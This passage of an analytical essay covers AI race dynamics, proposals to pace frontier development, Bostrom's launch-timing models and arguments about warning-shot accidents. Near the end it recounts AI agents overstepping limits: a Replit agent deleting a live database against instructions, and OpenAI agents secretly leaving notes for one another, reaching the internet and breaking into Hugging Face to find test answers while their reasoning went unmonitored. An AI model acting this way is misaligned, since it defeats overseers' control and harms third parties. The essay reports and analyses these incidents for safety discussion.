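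Yudkowsky is right that a coercive plan is still coercive when it is shared, but a shared plan is harder for one mistaken company to launch. MIRI's researchers later drafted a treaty that would rely on governments, and it is closer to Critch's process than to a pivotal act.

### Why companies build what they call dangerous

In a 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they felt its leadership did not take the dangers of AI seriously enough. They then started another company to build the same technology. In his September essay, Amodei argued that refusing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

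Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that developers can change the odds by being careful, so he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He also believes Anthropic makes other companies more careful, in what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in the practice. He admits this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

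Whether a careful newcomer helps depends on how the developers' risks combine. Suppose any one developer's failure would be fatal for humanity, and two developers each have an independent 50% chance of avoiding failure. Humanity's chance of survival is then 25%. Adding a third developer with a 90% chance lowers it to 22.5%, even though the newcomer is by far the safest. The newcomer helps only if it makes the others safer, and raising each of their chances from 50% to about 53% would be enough. If competition makes them hurry and their chances fall to 45%, humanity's chance drops to about 18%.

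If the first powerful system decides the outcome, the newcomer can help just by winning, which would raise humanity's chance from 50% to 90%. "Others would do it worse" is a good reason to join that kind of race. But Amodei says the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. So his case must rest largely on Anthropic's influence over its rivals, and his evidence of that influence is mostly his own experience of recruiting.

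He is also an interested party. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Like the owners of the insolvent bank, a company's shareholders take risks whose losses fall partly on other people.

The blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep a more openly competitive option available. Under his "Plan C", the more careful companies would build powerful AI as far ahead of the others as possible, spend the lead on making it safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up. This is a fallback, since Alexander would prefer a pause that everyone agrees to or, failing that, a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously, according to *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026).

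Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that Plan C amounts to the same thing as a jingoistic call for America to win, because both rest on the assumption that "we are the good guys" and should therefore accelerate. Several companies could sincerely believe they are the good guys, and if they all followed Plan C, perhaps none would have a lead to use for safety.

### Joint limits

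Good judgement alone cannot solve the problem that competition creates. Axios describes the AI companies as in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each does better by continuing, no matter what the others do, although all would be better off if everyone slowed down. Several proposals in 2026 were meant to change this by replacing the companies' separate decisions with shared limits.

The employees' July letter made the most modest request. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, it asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, so the letter alone did not limit anyone's gamble. OpenAI endorsed the effort and said that AI development might eventually accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*,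 sets out the case for starting early, which is that companies without that groundwork will either fail to coordinate or have to do it by much worse means.

Amodei went further in November and proposed a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, lists its five parts:

- risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally
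- mandatory tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block both releases and internal training
- independent evaluators working inside the companies
- a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to improve its successor
- capability thresholds that a model may pass only if its safety and security have improved to match

The power to block training addresses the unilateralist's curse most directly, because it takes the final decision away from the most optimistic company. The waiting period would still leave every company making its own attempt, though perhaps with better odds. If any failure is fatal, three independent developers would each need about a 96.5% chance of success to give humanity a 90% chance of survival.

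Amodei suggested an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted 14 days on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to commercial pressure. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls these steps experiments, and they slow Anthropic down without binding other developers.

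The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that 14 days for each of six more generations of models would give humanity 84 more days. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Others think Amodei's plan goes too far, or distrust its source. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports little enthusiasm for it outside Anthropic.

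Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, responded favourably to Amodei's September plan, according to Karpf. Parekh notes that in November Amodei credited OpenAI with a new measure of capability, perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Capability thresholds need a measure of this kind, but a shared limit does little if models can become much more capable without the measure showing it.

Until there is a joint limit, each company has to decide for itself what to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, offers a reason not to stop. It argues that safety is expensive, so companies need a lead to afford it, and that if the leaders paused, the companies behind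 would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests a pause that largely avoids this objection. One company would stop its capabilities research and move the staff to alignment and products. If the others did not follow, it would resume training, having lost part of its lead. If they did, the pause could grow into a joint limit without the companies first negotiating the whole agreement. Irving warns that conditional promises require companies to act on ambiguous evidence, which they rarely do, and it may be hard to tell whether a rival has stopped.

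An agreement that needs everyone's consent also faces the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that any one party can block a treaty that all must ratify. If five parties each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good agreement, it fails 67% of the time. A national law avoids this problem among American companies, because Congress does not need their consent, but an agreement between the United States and China needs the consent of both governments.

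## Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

Anyone who wants AI companies to slow down together must think the benefits of delay outweigh the harm. Nick Bostrom has tried to measure that harm in years of human life. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might prevent most of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building it to risky heart surgery and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. The operation may kill the patient at once, but a patient who refuses it can expect to live only a few more months.

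Bostrom's patient fears a world that does not build superintelligence, which is the opposite of Yudkowsky's fear. The patient's fear makes sense on a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom adopts this view for the whole paper and leaves for later an *impersonal* view, which would also count people who may or may not be born.

### Launching now or never

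Suppose the only choice is between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that a successful launch would lower everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

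If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, people can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years on average. This is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%. The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If life afterwards is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence extends life expectancy only to 60 years and leaves its quality unchanged, the limit falls to 33%.

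At a risk of 97.1%, launching is close to a mean-preserving spread. The average is still 40 years of life, but a person would probably die immediately and has only a small chance of living 1,400 years, so a risk-averse person would refuse. At a risk of 50%, the average rises to 700 years. Bostrom's case for launching therefore depends on a much higher average, which compensates people for the wider spread.

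### How long to wait

Developers can also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom's next model has an initial risk *p*₀ that falls by the same percentage every year. If *g* is the yearly fall and *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the risk after *t* years is *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*), and the average number of years people have left is

(1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

The model calculates a person's expected remaining life by adding two parts. The first is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. The total is highest if the launch happens when the risk of failure has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one, and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces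 the risk. If the risk is already lower than that, the best time to launch is now. When safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, this level is 18.6%, and a risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to reach it.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
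| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

This table has 31.4 years where Bostrom's has 14.3. A reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the results and found the error in Bostrom's table.

In Bostrom's model, long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety research is slow but still useful. If research is fast, the risk is soon small enough to launch. If research achieves nothing, people die while they wait and the launch is as dangerous as before, so launching immediately is best even at a risk of 95%.

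### Discounting, quality and caution

Bostrom then adds three refinements, one after another. The next table shows the best wait when the risk falls by 10% a year.

| Version of the model | Risk today 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts years of life equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discounts future years by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also makes life after launch twice as good | Now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
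| Also gives each extra year less value than the last | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

*Discounting* means caring less about a year of life the further away it is. It has a large effect on the choice between launching now and never, although it looks unimportant in the table. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk then drops from 97% to 44%.

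Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high. But a 3% rate does produce them for the people most worried about AI. Someone who puts the risk at 95% and expects safety research to cut it by 1% a year should wait 93 years at that rate, compared with 31 years without discounting.

A better life after the launch gives people more reason to launch early, but only up to a point, because it also gives them more reason to wait until the launch is safer. With the same 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, nobody should launch immediately if the risk is above about 34%, however good the future might be.

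Bostrom's last refinement adds risk aversion. He observes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. To model this, he makes the value of *x* years proportional to *x* raised to the power 0.74, an exponent in the middle of the range that health economists have estimated. He finds that even substantial risk aversion does not radically change the results.

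That conclusion covers only fairly mild caution. Leaving discounting aside, someone this cautious with 40 years left would risk all of them on a coin toss to win anything more than about 102 years. Many people would surely want better terms, and risk-weighted expected utility allows for much more caution.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. In the basic formula, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone who expects to live five more years should want an immediate launch, while someone who expects to live 60 should want to wait almost 13 years. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and the old and ill are less able to wait for a safer one. Many philosophers favour giving priority to the worse off, which would therefore usually bring the best date forward.

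Bostrom considers the view that a person who has lived about 70 years gains little from living longer, which would push back the optimal launch date. He rejects it, partly because a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over found that more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The forum post *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence* points out that Western politicians tend to be old, which gives them an extra reason to rush.

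### Pausing at the last moment

Researchers may make their fastest progress on safety once they have the finished system to study. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk that launching AGI kills everyone falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first few months after AGI becomes possible, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. If AGI were possible today and the risk were 50%, the best pause would last 1.3 years, until the quick progress ends. The risk at launch would then be about 26%.

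In a similar scenario, AGI is ten years away, but developers can build it sooner. If the risk today is 20% or 50%, they should build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The advice assumes that the system can cause a catastrophe only once somebody launches it, so studying it beforehand is safe, and that the developers are able to stop. Many pessimists would reject both assumptions. The agents that got out of OpenAI in the summer of 2026 did so without anyone launching them. Bostrom notes that the leading company is only a few months ahead of its rivals, which would not cover a pause of 1.3 years.

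Another version of the model includes safety tests. Developers do not know how dangerous the system is, so they launch sooner if it passes the tests and later if it fails. In one scenario, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, but people are better off overall because the earlier launch saves lives. Test results move estimates of the risk up and down without exposing anyone to a disaster. This kind of volatility is useful to a pessimist if decision-makers are willing to act on bad results.

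Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. People may pause too early, decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. An exemption for national security could move AI development into the military, and a ban in some countries could move it to less careful ones. Computer hardware may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. Enforcing a ban might require a dangerous amount of state control. Campaigning for one could turn some people to violence.

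Bostrom thinks the least risky kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because it ends automatically when a rival catches up. One critic replied that most of Bostrom's list describes pauses that fail, and that this is a reason to design a good one. That is a fair defence of a planned halt like MIRI's, but it is less useful to someone hoping that an accident or a crash will slow AI down, because the resulting delay would not be designed.

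### Which baseline is bad?

Without superintelligence, almost everyone alive today will die within a century, but the human species might last for a very long time. So the first two premises of the argument for volatility, that the baseline falls short of success and that it is near the floor, can be true for individuals but false for humanity.

Two kinds of pessimist can therefore want opposite gambles. Someone who mainly fears ageing has a reason to gamble on an early launch, while someone who expects AI to kill everyone has a reason to gamble on whatever might prevent an early launch. If a fire in a chip factory delays superintelligence by two years, the person who fears AI may see a reprieve, but the person who fears ageing will expect about 124 million more people to die before a cure for ageing arrives.

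In a 2021 model that Bostrom cites, Binder looks for the launch date that gives humanity as a species the best chance of reaching safety. Binder assumes that a successful launch makes humanity safe and an unsuccessful one causes extinction. Waiting makes a launch more likely to succeed but leaves more time for something else, such as an engineered pandemic, to cause extinction first. The best date is when the yearly percentage increase in the chance of success has fallen to the yearly risk of extinction from other causes.

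If *h* is that yearly risk and the danger from AI falls at a steady rate *r*, as in Bostrom's model, the rule is to launch once the danger has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *r*). If the danger falls by 10% a year, an individual's 2.5% yearly risk of death gives a threshold of 19%, almost the same as Bostrom's result, and an extinction risk of 0.1% a year gives about 0.9%. Starting from a danger of 50%, individuals should wait about nine years and the species about 38.

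Binder noticed that a new safety technique can make extinction more likely, because people who care mostly about their own survival will accept more danger than is best for humanity. In this example, reducing the danger from 25% to 18% would persuade them to launch immediately instead of waiting.

The best launch date for the species depends heavily on how safe humanity is without AI. If the extinction risk from other causes were 1% a year, the best wait would fall from 38 years to about 17. Bostrom expects this risk to rise as other powerful technologies appear. He also cites Aschenbrenner's (2020) argument that faster growth can improve humanity's long-run chances by getting it through a dangerous period sooner, even if it adds short-run risk. An older essay, *Differential technological development*, applied a simple model to a 2008 survey of people at a conference on global catastrophes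 and found that faster AI progress could easily lower the total risk of extinction.

One of Bostrom's critics on the forum thinks humanity would probably rebuild after most catastrophes, so concern for the distant future is no reason to hurry. These estimates are at least as uncertain as those for AI. Bostrom agrees that even the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach if people could make themselves safe both individually and as a civilisation.

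The two pessimists sometimes agree. The next table shows how many years people would live on average if a shock delayed the launch by ten years, according to Bostrom's basic formula.

| Risk if launched today | Launch today | Ten-year delay, risk falls 10% a year | Ten-year delay, risk does not fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,260 | 1,061 | 990 |
| 50% | 700 | 909 | 554 |
| 90% | 140 | 757 | 118 |

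A person who puts the risk at 90% should welcome a useful delay even on selfish grounds, because it multiplies their life expectancy by more than five. A wasted delay makes people worse off, unless the risk is above about 97%, in which case it would be better never to launch. This supports Yudkowsky's 2021 complaint that frightening the public might gain time that nobody had a plan for using. Someone who hopes for a shock has to explain who would do the safety research during the delay, and why the shock wouldn't stop that research too. The table also doesn't count people killed by the shock itself.

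### Consent, future generations and the 97% figure

The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% risk of everyone dying in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made the related argument on the forum that, in Bostrom's surgery analogy, the operation seems to go ahead regardless of what the patient wants.

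Bostrom replied to Kulveit that a patient normally makes the final decision, and that working out the trade-offs can help them choose. He also expects that whatever process settles the future of AI will not be the most legitimate one, so he asks how people can influence it for the better. These points explain why his calculations could be useful, but they do not answer Häggström's objection. A heart patient can refuse surgery without putting anyone else at risk, whereas a launch puts everyone at risk, including those who refused.

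Häggström also objects to leaving out future generations. Bostrom says he is setting them aside, which Häggström calls a "deniability clause" because it would let Bostrom disown any reckless policy that readers took from the paper. On the forum, Oliver Habryka argued that if earlier generations had left future people out of their reasoning, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

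Bostrom answered that he considers the person-affecting view one part of a more complicated ethical view, not correct by itself, and thinks it is worth working out what each part implies. He had done this for the impersonal view in earlier papers, one of which showed that very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely. He meant to include an impersonal analysis this time too, but cut it for length and says he may never write it.

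That defence is reasonable for a philosophy paper, and Bostrom says plainly that his models do not support any particular policy. But Habryka is right that Bostrom sometimes leaves out the qualification. In his conclusion, Bostrom calls surgery the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence, without adding that this holds only if future generations do not count.

The reader who found the slip in the table also tested how a modest concern for future people would change the results, supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the launch moves from eight months away to 11 years away. The risk at launch drops from about 19% to 6%, and people can still expect to live about 1,000 years. In every case Bostrom had considered, the wait became at least four years.

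The same critic attacked the 97% figure using one of Bostrom's footnotes, which allows the risk to mean the expected share of humanity that dies. In the simple model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is then no worse than certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, and the first is arguably worse because it will probably leave nobody alive to have children.

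Bostrom replied that the figure marks only the point below which launching raises life expectancy, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing a random group of people differently from allowing technology to progress. He has also said that he chose 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to make the point that launching can raise life expectancy even when the risk is high. Yet in the conclusion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he suggests that the tolerable chance of building a misaligned superintelligence could be as high as 100%, because a misaligned system might not kill everyone.

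That suggestion assumes that death is the worst thing a misaligned system could cause. Another forum critic pointed out that an AI loyal to a few powerful people might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. A commenter who puts great weight on preventing suffering said that, with different values, they would sympathise with the intuition that "maybe we should increase the variance", since civilisation already seemed to be in such a bad state. But they opposed an early launch because of what a failure might lead to. If fates worse than death are possible, someone with 40 ordinary years left could end up far worse off than if they died, so the 97% limit is too high even for a person who cares about nobody else.

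## Early AI accidents as warnings

Bostrom's models assume that safety research makes AI less likely to kill everyone. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue that safety measures could make this more likely. Preventing small failures now may postpone the first serious failure until AI is powerful enough to do far more damage. They present this argument as a puzzle because its reasoning looks sound but its conclusion looks absurd. A pessimist who accepts the argument, however, has a reason to hope for an accident soon.

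### The doomed rock climber

Suppose a climber is certain to fall eventually. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. Falling now would break a few bones, but falling from higher up would kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

Cappelen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI, using four premises:

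1. AI is certain to have a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected consequences.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

If all four are true, nobody should provide safety measures for AI. The argument doesn't apply to safety measures in general, because a door lock, for example, doesn't help anyone make burglary more dangerous.

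The numbers in the next table are illustrations, not estimates. They show when the first failure might happen with and without a safety measure.

| First failure | Deaths | Chance without the measure | Chance with the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10,000 | 60% | 20% |
| Middle | 1 million | 30% | 30% |
| Late | 100 million | 10% | 50% |
| Average deaths | | 10.3 million | 50.3 million |

The measure makes an early failure much less likely, but it multiplies the average number of deaths by about five. This result depends heavily on the assumption that failure is certain. If the measure could also prevent failure altogether, it would need about an 80% chance of doing so to bring the average back down to 10.3 million. If harm rose less steeply, a smaller chance would be enough.

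One forum reply asked whether the paper assumed its conclusion. That is a little unfair, since it is much easier to believe that AI will someday cause 10,000 deaths than that it will cause extinction. Another reply pointed out that the main safety measure many pessimists want is a pause. A pause keeps the climber where she is instead of helping her go higher, as chalk does, so the third premise is false for a halt like the one MIRI proposes.

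### Three replies

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt the objection that safety can improve faster than danger grows. Safety measures rely on fallible people and equipment, such as programmers, regulators and off switches. Safety also requires increasing precision, while a powerful system can do damage without being precise. Finally, developers could use powerful AI to improve safety, but even if safety and danger stayed roughly level, danger would sometimes get ahead. The later this first happened, the worse the result would be.

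These are good reasons to doubt that safety will be perfect, but imperfect safety can still prevent the worst outcome. Two of the three philosophers, Cappelen and Hawthorne, later wrote *AI Survival Stories* (2025) with Simon Goldstein. It describes four layers of protection: technical limits on AI, a ban, AI systems whose goals don't lead them to destroy humanity, and oversight that catches the systems whose goals do. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones fail, the chance that AI destroys humanity is 6.25%. At 10% each, it is about 66%. Someone could accept either figure and still be certain that AI will cause 10,000 deaths at some point.

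In a published response to that paper, Rory Svarc argues that AI systems whose goals conflict with ours won't necessarily destroy us, since countries with conflicting goals mostly coexist. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that countries deter each other because they can hurt each other, but people may be unable to deter a far more powerful AI.

Another reply to the climber argument is that people can limit the damage when AI fails, as a net would catch a falling climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that limiting damage relies on the same fallible people, and that reversing damage is usually harder than causing it. For example, anyone can make a ripple in a pond by throwing a stone, but cancelling it takes great precision. They allow an exception for measures that both prevent failures and soften them. Handles fixed to the rock face would let the climber get higher before she fell,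 but she could also grab them on the way down.

The last reply is that people learn from failures. A climber may learn more from a broken ankle than from a bruise, so a measure that makes the first fall worse might prevent later ones. Cappelen and colleagues respond that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. This misses the point that one fall can change what happens on the next climb. Their better answer is that people may learn too slowly to keep up with AI. They admit they have no decisive argument against someone who expects a serious first fall to end all climbing for good.

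A related objection concerns failures that no one can prevent. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much larger, but you should obviously save it. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but they say AI is a less clear case, because the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself.

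An early accident is worth having only if it improves what people do afterwards. Suppose a later AI failure would kill 100 million people, and an early accident that kills 10,000 has a 5% chance of provoking a response that prevents the later failure. The accident then saves about 5 million lives on average. But if the safety measure that would have prevented the accident also has a 10% chance of preventing the later failure, the measure saves about 10 million.

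### An earlier failure or a wider spread

Wanting AI to fail early is different from wanting a wider spread of outcomes. In the table above, a failure in the middle period kills 1 million people. If a shock made the first failure equally likely to come early or late, the average death toll would be about 50 million, because a late failure adds far more deaths than an early one avoids. Cappelen and colleagues likewise say that measures to limit damage should not spread out the possible dates of failure. Someone who accepts the climber argument should therefore usually want a less volatile transition, with an early first failure at a predictable time.

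The exception is when the harm cannot get any worse. Once a climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing higher doesn't make a fall more harmful. If a pessimist expects the first failure to come when AI can already kill everyone, a shock that makes its timing less certain could help, because an earlier failure might be survivable and a later one would be no worse. This again assumes that the baseline outcome is close to the worst possible. Cappelen and colleagues suspect that the harm from AI has no such limit, since AI could also enslave and torture people.

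### Using an accident to win a ban

A *warning shot* is an accident serious enough to alarm people but small enough for humanity to survive. *AI Survival Stories* illustrates the possible value of warning shots with a hypothetical AI system that could destroy a small city in 2030. A safety technology stops it, so nobody is alarmed and development continues. In 2040, a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, governments might have banned further development in time.

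*AI Survival Stories* therefore recommends *accident leveraging*, which means working to raise the chance that an accident or near-accident leads to a ban. A ban is more likely if the accident is large and clearly caused by AI, though larger accidents are less likely to happen. A ban is also more likely if the system has no easy fix, because otherwise people will fix it and carry on.

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that a suitable accident will happen. If AI kills a few people, companies that profit from it can call the deaths a technical glitch. If it nearly kills everyone, it may be too late to respond. And a misaligned system might behave well until it is powerful enough to win, giving no warning. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh adds that some risks build up without causing accidents. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks gradually reduced their cash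 reserves. While reserves were still adequate, a bank in trouble could borrow from the others, so its problems did not lead to stricter rules. She suggests testing how well institutions would withstand a shock, as central banks now do with commercial banks.

Relying on accidents also raises a moral problem. Vredenburgh imagines a regulator who cannot get a ban on dangerous AI passed and so leaves safety rules weak in the hope of an accident. The regulator would be using the victims as a means of helping others. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they want to use accidents, not cause or allow them. But they also say in *AI Survival Stories* that people who favour accident leveraging may have reason to prefer making companies pay for harm over requiring licences, partly because licences prevent more accidents. It is hard to prefer that rule for that reason without, to some extent,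 allowing accidents.

Sterri and Skjelbred argue that a different shock could have this effect: if AI replaced workers quickly enough, angry labour movements around the world could demand a ban on advanced AI research. Gradual job losses would be less effective, they argue, because workers might blame themselves and governments could calm them with small concessions. They therefore suggest that people worried about extinction may have reason to support faster automation for now and to oppose policies that soften its effects. This is unusually close to a direct defence of the argument for volatility.

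Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also explain how encouraging job losses could go wrong. Skilled people who lose their jobs might use AI to commit atrocities, voters might turn to authoritarian leaders, and international tension might make nuclear war more likely. Safety advocates who had encouraged the job losses would also have trouble leading a workers' movement against those losses. They found no good example of labour unrest that permanently stopped automation. The closest was New Jersey, where it is still illegal for drivers to pump their own petrol. They add that unrest in one country may not affect AI policy in another, and that AI becomes harder to remove as more of the economy depends on it.

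### When disasters change policy

*AI Survival Stories* gives several examples of accidents that held back a technology. The Hindenburg disaster ended the use of passenger airships, and the Three Mile Island accident made it much harder to build nuclear plants in the United States, although it injured nobody. American utilities had already been cancelling reactor orders for several years, so the nuclear example is weaker than it looks. It also shows that people can learn a harmful lesson from an accident, because some coal plants ran in place of nuclear ones and added to air pollution, which kills roughly 7 million people a year.

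In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied *focusing events*, which are sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time. He argues that a disaster draws attention to a problem, but what follows depends on whether an organised group is ready to use that attention. After American earthquakes, scientists and engineers pressed for safer buildings and more research. No comparable group pressed for change after hurricanes, so Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 led to a major law the following year, but Congress had been arguing over similar bills for more than a decade. After Three Mile Island, opponents of nuclear power said the accident showed the danger, while supporters said the safety systems had worked.

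Birkland's cases are few and mostly concern the US Congress, but two international disasters fit his account quite well. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for almost three days, by which time a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted two conventions. One requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours, and the other helps countries request and offer assistance. The negotiators could build on voluntary guidelines that experts had already written on both subjects. The conventions also required little of governments because they did not oblige them to make reactors safer, and a convention on reactor safety was not adopted until 1994.

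Covid-19 did far more harm than Chernobyl but has produced a slower response. Chernobyl killed about 30 people within a few months and may cause several thousand deaths from cancer. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the pandemic led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. WHO members strengthened their existing health rules in 2024 and adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began. But they postponed deciding how to share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them, and countries could not sign the agreement until they had agreed on this. The United States had already announced that it was leaving the WHO.

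The pandemic agreement involved larger commitments than the Chernobyl conventions, because sharing vaccines in an emergency is much more expensive than reporting an accident. Covid-19 had also divided people over lockdowns and vaccines, which made cooperation harder. A worse disaster therefore does not reliably lead to better policy. Pessimists who hope an AI accident will lead to a worldwide halt are hoping for countries to make a far larger commitment than in either case.

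### AI accidents in 2025 and 2026

The AI accidents of 2025 were fairly small. In July, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it to change nothing. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones. In November, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic banned the hackers' accounts and warned the victims. The companies dealt with the immediate problems, and AI development carried on.

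For an accident to do any good, somebody has to detect it and tell the people who need to know. Those people then need a remedy and the power to use it. OpenAI had trouble with the first two steps in 2026. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software service in May and used the same service to reach the internet, though they were not supposed to do either. A team noticed in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the service in early July did not know how significant the agents' behavior was. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the notes, and restarted their cybersecurity tests.

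The agents soon found another way to communicate. Some were stuck on test problems that no OpenAI model had solved, and they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The alert that led OpenAI to investigate came about a week afterwards. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later.

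OpenAI responded quickly once it understood what had happened. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for the latest models the company meant to release. In August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. Under its new rules, staff who receive a serious alert must stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which is a substantial expense. The monitoring may still miss some problems, because a model's written reasoning does not always reveal its real goals, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out.

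OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. AI agents clearly caused it, which is one of the three features that *AI Survival Stories* recommends. But it killed nobody, and much of the problem looked fixable. OpenAI later found that running the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to attack other systems more than a hundredfold.

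People also disagreed about what the incident meant, as they had after Three Mile Island. Transformer, a publication about AI, called it a textbook case of misalignment and loss of control. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the agent was "rogue" in the sense of going far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not in the sense of having developed malicious goals. Komaitis (2026), in *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's 'Rogue' Agent Isn't Alignment*, worried that the debate over alignment and containment was distracting from a more important lesson.

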